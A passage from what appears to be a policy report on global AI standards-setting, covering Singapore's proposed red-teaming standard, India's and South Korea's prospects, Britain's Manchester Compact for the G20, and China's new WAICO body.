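Labels also have to work across borders, since someone can make a video in Hangzhou and post it in Paris. But a platform can easily read two metadata formats, so there is less pressure to agree on one. If European regulators accepted China's metadata as a valid way of marking a file, the 25 per cent would rise to more than half. They may hesitate because China's format identifies the service that produced the content, and a government could use that information to trace critics as well as fakes.

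### Room for South Korea, India and Singapore

A country that starts writing AI standards now is unlikely to see them widely used by 2030. South Korea, India and Singapore have already started, and their measurement methods have a better chance of being adopted than their legal requirements. Companies and governments lose nothing by adopting a good method for counting unsafe answers, so it meets less opposition.

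Among latecomers, Singapore has the best opening to shape AI safety standards. Its proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, adds to a shared series and comes with working software. Wasi and colleagues note that South-East Asia's AI guidance has no enforceable technical requirements, so the region also needs such a standard. Singapore faces competition there from China, which has projects in Cambodia and Laos. The proposed standard must still pass its ballots. The author estimates a 40 per cent chance that regulators or public buyers in at least three other countries will refer to 42119-8 by the end of 2030.

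India could repeat what it did with identity software by giving away a testing tool that other governments can run and change. It could start from the framework for assessing the fairness of AI systems that its Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published, which Wasi and colleagues cite as an example of how to include thresholds and test scenarios in a standard report. The Indian government also buys enough to give suppliers a reason to comply. Its weak point is staffing, since many of its registered experts in SC 42 have stopped responding.

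South Korea has companies that sell phones and appliances worldwide, so it could lead on testing AI that runs on the device. That would build on its SC 42 project on lightweight AI. Its test method would spread faster if Samsung or LG used it on their own products, but few of the Koreans who hold ISO and IEC posts come from companies.

Middle-sized countries can block a draft standard more easily than they can write one. If all 49 of SC 42's P-members voted on an enquiry draft and nobody else did, 13 votes against would defeat it. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that such countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. A group that only blocked drafts would leave more room for national rules, so its members would do better to agree on a few test methods and use them at home.

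### The Manchester Compact and China's new organisation

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would seek a common set of global principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law.

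*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for the proposed Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

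Incident reporting is the most promising of these aims. Most countries lack a stable system for it, and a shared form and severity scale would not require any country to release a secret test. The author estimates a 15 per cent chance that G20 leaders will endorse a specific reporting format or test procedure, rather than principles alone, by the end of 2027. If the United States and China both endorsed one, the estimated chance of a common test that includes China would rise from 15 to about 35 per cent. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) also concludes that Britain needs both countries' support.

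China proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Carnegie (2026) found that the proposal gave few administrative details. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Vietnam and Brunei among the countries that signed two weeks later. Xinhua reported that there were 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement.

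WAICO is outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. It is unclear how WAICO would do this. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues for an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the agreement's terms as promoting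 cooperation and governance, and mentions no inspection powers.

WAICO could matter more as a channel for Chinese standards. China says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for poorer countries, where China's translated standards face the fewest competitors. WAICO's members could also vote together at the ITU or in SC 42, though China struggled to assemble such a coalition for its New IP proposal. If WAICO published its own test or certificate and ten members required it in public contracts, AI standards would be splitting by region in a way they have not yet. If it instead asked its members to adopt SC 42's texts, it would help spread international standards to countries that seldom send anyone to the committee.
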